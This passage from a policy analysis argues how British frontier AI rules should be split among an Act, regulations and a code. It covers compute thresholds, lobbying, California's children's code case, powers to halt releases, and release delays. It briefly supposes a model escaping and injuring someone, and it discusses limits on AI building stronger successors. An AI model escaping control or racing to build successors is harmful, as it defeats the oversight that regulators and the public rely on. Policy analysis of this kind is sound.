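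The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Anthropic (2026) also proposed 10^25 in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Rule | Model at 7.8 × 10^25 | With twice the reinforcement learning (1.08 × 10^26) |
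|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | Not covered | Covered |
| A 10^26 rule that counted only the original run | Not covered | Not covered |
| European Union | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered if the company is large enough | Covered if the company is large enough |

If California's law does not cover the model, the developer can release it without the report that the law requires for a frontier model. The developer's published framework need not cover the model, and the developer need not report an incident in which the model escapes and injures someone. This is true even if the model outperforms an older one that the law covers.

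A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. California's wording does not clearly count the operations used to train the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

California could have made the threshold easy to change. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, that stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set new thresholds by regulation. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power, but legislators had removed it by September 2025, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The Department of Technology will instead recommend changes once a year, starting by 1 January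 2027, and the legislature will have to pass another Act to adopt them.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether a definition is simple, whether a company can apply it before training begins, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour a compute threshold over a test of what the model can do, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high, so outsiders are less able to check the number than legislators assumed.

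A code could not solve this problem alone, because it explains duties that companies already have, and a company below the threshold has none. In Britain, it would be better for the Act to describe the covered models in words, such as those capable of contributing to severe harm, and for regulations to set the numerical threshold and say what counts towards it. The code could then give worked examples and list tests that would alert a developer to a dangerous model below the threshold.

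A lower threshold would only work for a while. The same LessWrong user guesses that new training methods in 2026 achieved the same results with about a third of the compute. If that happened every year, a developer could match the hypothetical model with 2.6 × 10^25 operations after one year and 8.7 × 10^24 after two, which is below even Anthropic's proposed threshold. Anthropic suggests reviewing the threshold annually and eventually replacing it with one based on capabilities.

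### Whether codes keep up any better

British regulators have taken between about a year (Ofcom) and almost five years (the ICO) to revise their codes. The compute threshold lasted three years, from an executive order through several bills, before Kaplan's disclosure showed how much it missed. In that time, a regulator working at Ofcom's pace could have revised a code two or three times, while one working at the ICO's pace would not have revised it at all.

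An outdated provision in a code does less damage than one in an Act, because the code allows a better method to be used. But this is true only if the regulator has enough staff to review its code and a statutory deadline for doing so.

### Who writes better detail

The history of the compute threshold suggests that legislators handle technical detail poorly, because they borrowed a number and then gave up the easiest way to correct it. They also had little time. In July 2025, the California State Assembly analysed committee amendments to SB 53 that would have made developers disclose when a model crossed a capability threshold, and that added a revenue test of $100 million. By September, the legislature had raised the revenue figure to $500 million and rewritten several other definitions.

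In September 2024, when ministers were still planning an AI bill, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* advised them to keep thresholds, evaluation methods and reporting formats out of the Act and delegate these details to "competent and sufficiently resourced authorities". The paper, which drew on industry, academia and civil society, also warned that not all of the Seoul commitments would translate easily into law.

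Britain does not yet have such an authority for frontier AI. The same paper argued that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, because companies might stop trusting it. This worry is reasonable while the institute depends on their goodwill, but a legal right of access would make trust less important. The institute could also write the tests while a separate regulator enforced them.

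Critics are right that any regulator would know less than the companies, and the Carnegie Endowment accepts that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. But legislators know even less, and they have fewer chances to learn from mistakes. Regulators can also draw on outside expertise. Anthropic's framework would require each large developer to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, question the company, test its most capable models and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random.

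Staffing matters more than the choice between a code and detailed legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework under which a government body would evaluate each model before release. The body could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if the body missed its deadline. The strength of the check would therefore depend on whether the body had the capacity to finish its evaluations on time. The same paper notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government team could perhaps do the work faster than a new industry of private assessors.

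### Whether companies would follow it

British and EU experience suggests that companies adopt cheap, visible measures but are slower to change anything hidden or central to their business. The most dangerous work on frontier models is often both hidden and central. The fourth claim is the weakest of the four, at least for testing models before internal use and protecting model weights.

American law makes each company's framework enforceable against it rather than relying on goodwill, but an early dispute shows the limits of this approach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

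Here OpenAI had written the rule and had the best claim to know what it meant. If the rule had been in a code written by the regulator, the regulator could have clarified the wording and applied it to every developer. But a code would also have allowed OpenAI to argue that its own method was good enough. A binding rule against releasing a high-risk model without specified safeguards would have settled the matter more easily, provided the specified safeguards were the right ones.

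The complaint that codes create legal uncertainty is reasonable where an obligation is simple, such as publishing a report by the day of release. The law should state such obligations outright. Where the right method is still unknown, detailed legislation would give companies certainty about what to do without making those actions safe. Regulators can reduce the uncertainty of a code with worked examples and a safe harbour for narrow measures that they are confident about.

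The objection that industry influences codes applies equally to Acts. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies, and contrasts it with New York's stricter bill, the RAISE Act. Amendments later weakened the RAISE Act too. The version the legislature first passed would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments dropped the ban and cut both maximum penalties by 90%.

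Lobbying over a bill at least leaves a public record of amendments and votes. A regulator writing a code may meet companies many times between drafts, and each revision gives them another chance to ask for weaker requirements. The regulator should have to disclose its meetings, the replies it receives and its reasons for each change. This would help campaigners notice concessions, though few have the technical staff to argue with companies about them on equal terms.

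### California's copy of the Children's code

In 2022, California legislators also turned a British code into binding statute. Their Age-Appropriate Design Code Act took much of its content from the Children's code. Online services that children were likely to use would have had to give them high privacy by default and assess the risks of new features. The Act allowed penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent breaches and $7,500 for intentional ones.

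NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect. A federal judge blocked it in September 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court upheld the block on the risk assessment requirement and sent the rest of the case back for closer examination. The judge blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, and California appealed.

American free speech law explains much of this. The appeal court objected that the assessments would make companies tell the state whether they think their services might expose children to harmful content, and then reduce that risk. In the court's view, the First Amendment probably forbids the state to compel such opinions. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for restricting speech, and the ICO has fined MediaLab and Reddit partly for not carrying out a similar assessment.

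The case is therefore poor evidence that the content of the British code was unworkable, but it does illustrate a difference between advice and law. A phrase such as "the best interests of the child" can guide designers when it appears in a code, because a penalty must still rest on the parent duty. When the phrase appears in a statute with penalties per child, companies have good reason to ask exactly what it means. A frontier AI code will probably contain similar phrases, such as "a healthy risk culture", and it would be hard to defend making failure to meet them an offence in itself.

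American frontier AI laws might face the same constitutional argument, since they require companies to describe and assess risks in writing. The states would probably have a stronger case than California did, because reporting on whether a model can help make a weapon is less like judging the content a website shows its users.

### Powers that only an Act can give

A penalty after the event may come too late, because it cannot recover stolen weights or undo an attack on a hospital. The penalties in the American laws are also small. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. California's highest penalty for a single violation is less than a millionth of that.

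Legislation is most obviously needed for a power to stop a company before harm occurs. No code can supply that power, because an official needs authority from Parliament to order a business to stop something lawful.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to build its successors. A company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

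The proposal comes from the head of Anthropic, a company it would regulate, and rivals may suspect that the rules would suit Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response outside the company. Anthropic has at least taken some of the steps voluntarily. For example, it delayed a training run, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), federal legislation could become more likely when Democrats take control of Congress in January, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

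A power to stop a release can also do harm, for instance if officials use it to favour one company or punish another. Anthropic's June framework lists possible limits on this power. The agency might have to seek a court order, with temporary measures available in an emergency. It might also be allowed to act only for listed reasons, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe.

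Adopting the second limit for every case would be a mistake, because Parliament would leave the regulator unable to act on a danger it had found if the company and its evaluator had both overlooked it. California's November recommendations give the state more freedom, letting it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. A right to a quick appeal, like the one employers have against a prohibition notice, would be a better safeguard than forbidding the regulator to use its own judgement.

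These powers would still leave details for a code to settle. A 60-day wait before a "much stronger" model can help with research requires some way to measure strength. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss this way. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a limit based on loss alone would presumably miss any abilities gained there.

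The companies' own scientists are still debating the measure, so Parliament would be unwise to write one into an Act. The Act could instead create the power to impose a wait, regulations could set its length, and the code could explain how to compare two models.

### Whether regulation delays access

Ministers worry that a frontier AI law would make companies keep their models out of Britain. The best evidence on this is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Smith cited its figures, 7% for the UK and 11% for the EU, against the cyber bill's AI clause.

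GovAI identified 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the study ended before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

The delays mattered less than one might think from the percentages. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on GovAI's chosen index of capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, one of these top-ranked models, but European software developers could use it immediately. Meta accounted for a disproportionate share of the delays, with about 15% of its releases late or missing in the UK.

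Delays have also become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached Britain or the EU late. GovAI suggests that companies may have become better at compliance, or that regulators had by then explained how data protection law applied to language models. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but the second would support codes, because it implies that companies delayed releases partly because they didn't know what a broad duty required.

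GovAI thinks American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and a restricted version of Mythos. Britain could lose access to a model this way even if it never passed an AI law.

None of this shows how companies would react to a power to block releases, because nobody has yet used one. A compulsory wait before release would delay models by design, and ministers should openly defend the delay as necessary for checking them. A duty to publish documents that companies already prepare for California and the EU is much less likely to keep a model out of Britain.

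### Sorting the obligations

The four claims support dividing the rules among an Act, regulations and a code, rather than putting everything in a code. The Act would contain the duties and any power to compel, regulations would set the numerical thresholds for who is bound and how much risk is allowed, and the code would explain methods that are likely to change.

| Obligation | Where it belongs | Reason |
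|---|---|---|
| Keep severe risks within tolerable limits | Act | The code needs a parent duty, and this one should outlast any particular technology |
| Give the regulator access to models and records | Act | Only Parliament can authorise compulsory access and penalties for refusal |
| Obey an order to stop a release or a training run | Act | The power is severe enough to need limits and a right of appeal that ministers cannot remove |
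| Protect whistleblowers from retaliation | Act | The protection does not depend on technology, and employees need to be sure of it before they speak |
| Publish a safety framework, and a report by the day of release | Act | The rule is simple, easy to check and unlikely to go out of date |
| Report serious incidents | Act for the duty, regulations for the definition and deadline | California's definition missed an important incident in its first year |
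| Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Regulations | They must bind everyone, but the right numbers may change every year |
| The highest level of risk allowed | Regulations, under the affirmative procedure | This is a political choice, so both Houses should vote on it |
| Wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Regulations, under a power in the Act | The length must be binding, but nobody yet knows what it should be |
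| Test for dangerous capabilities | Code | Tests go out of date quickly, and a developer may have a better one |
| Protect model weights | Code, with sensitive details kept confidential | Attackers change their methods, and a public list of defences could help them |
| Choose competent, independent evaluators | Code at first, regulations later | The profession is new, so fixed qualifications could exclude good testers |
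| Explain what a framework and a model report should contain | Code | Good practice is still developing, and companies differ in what they build |
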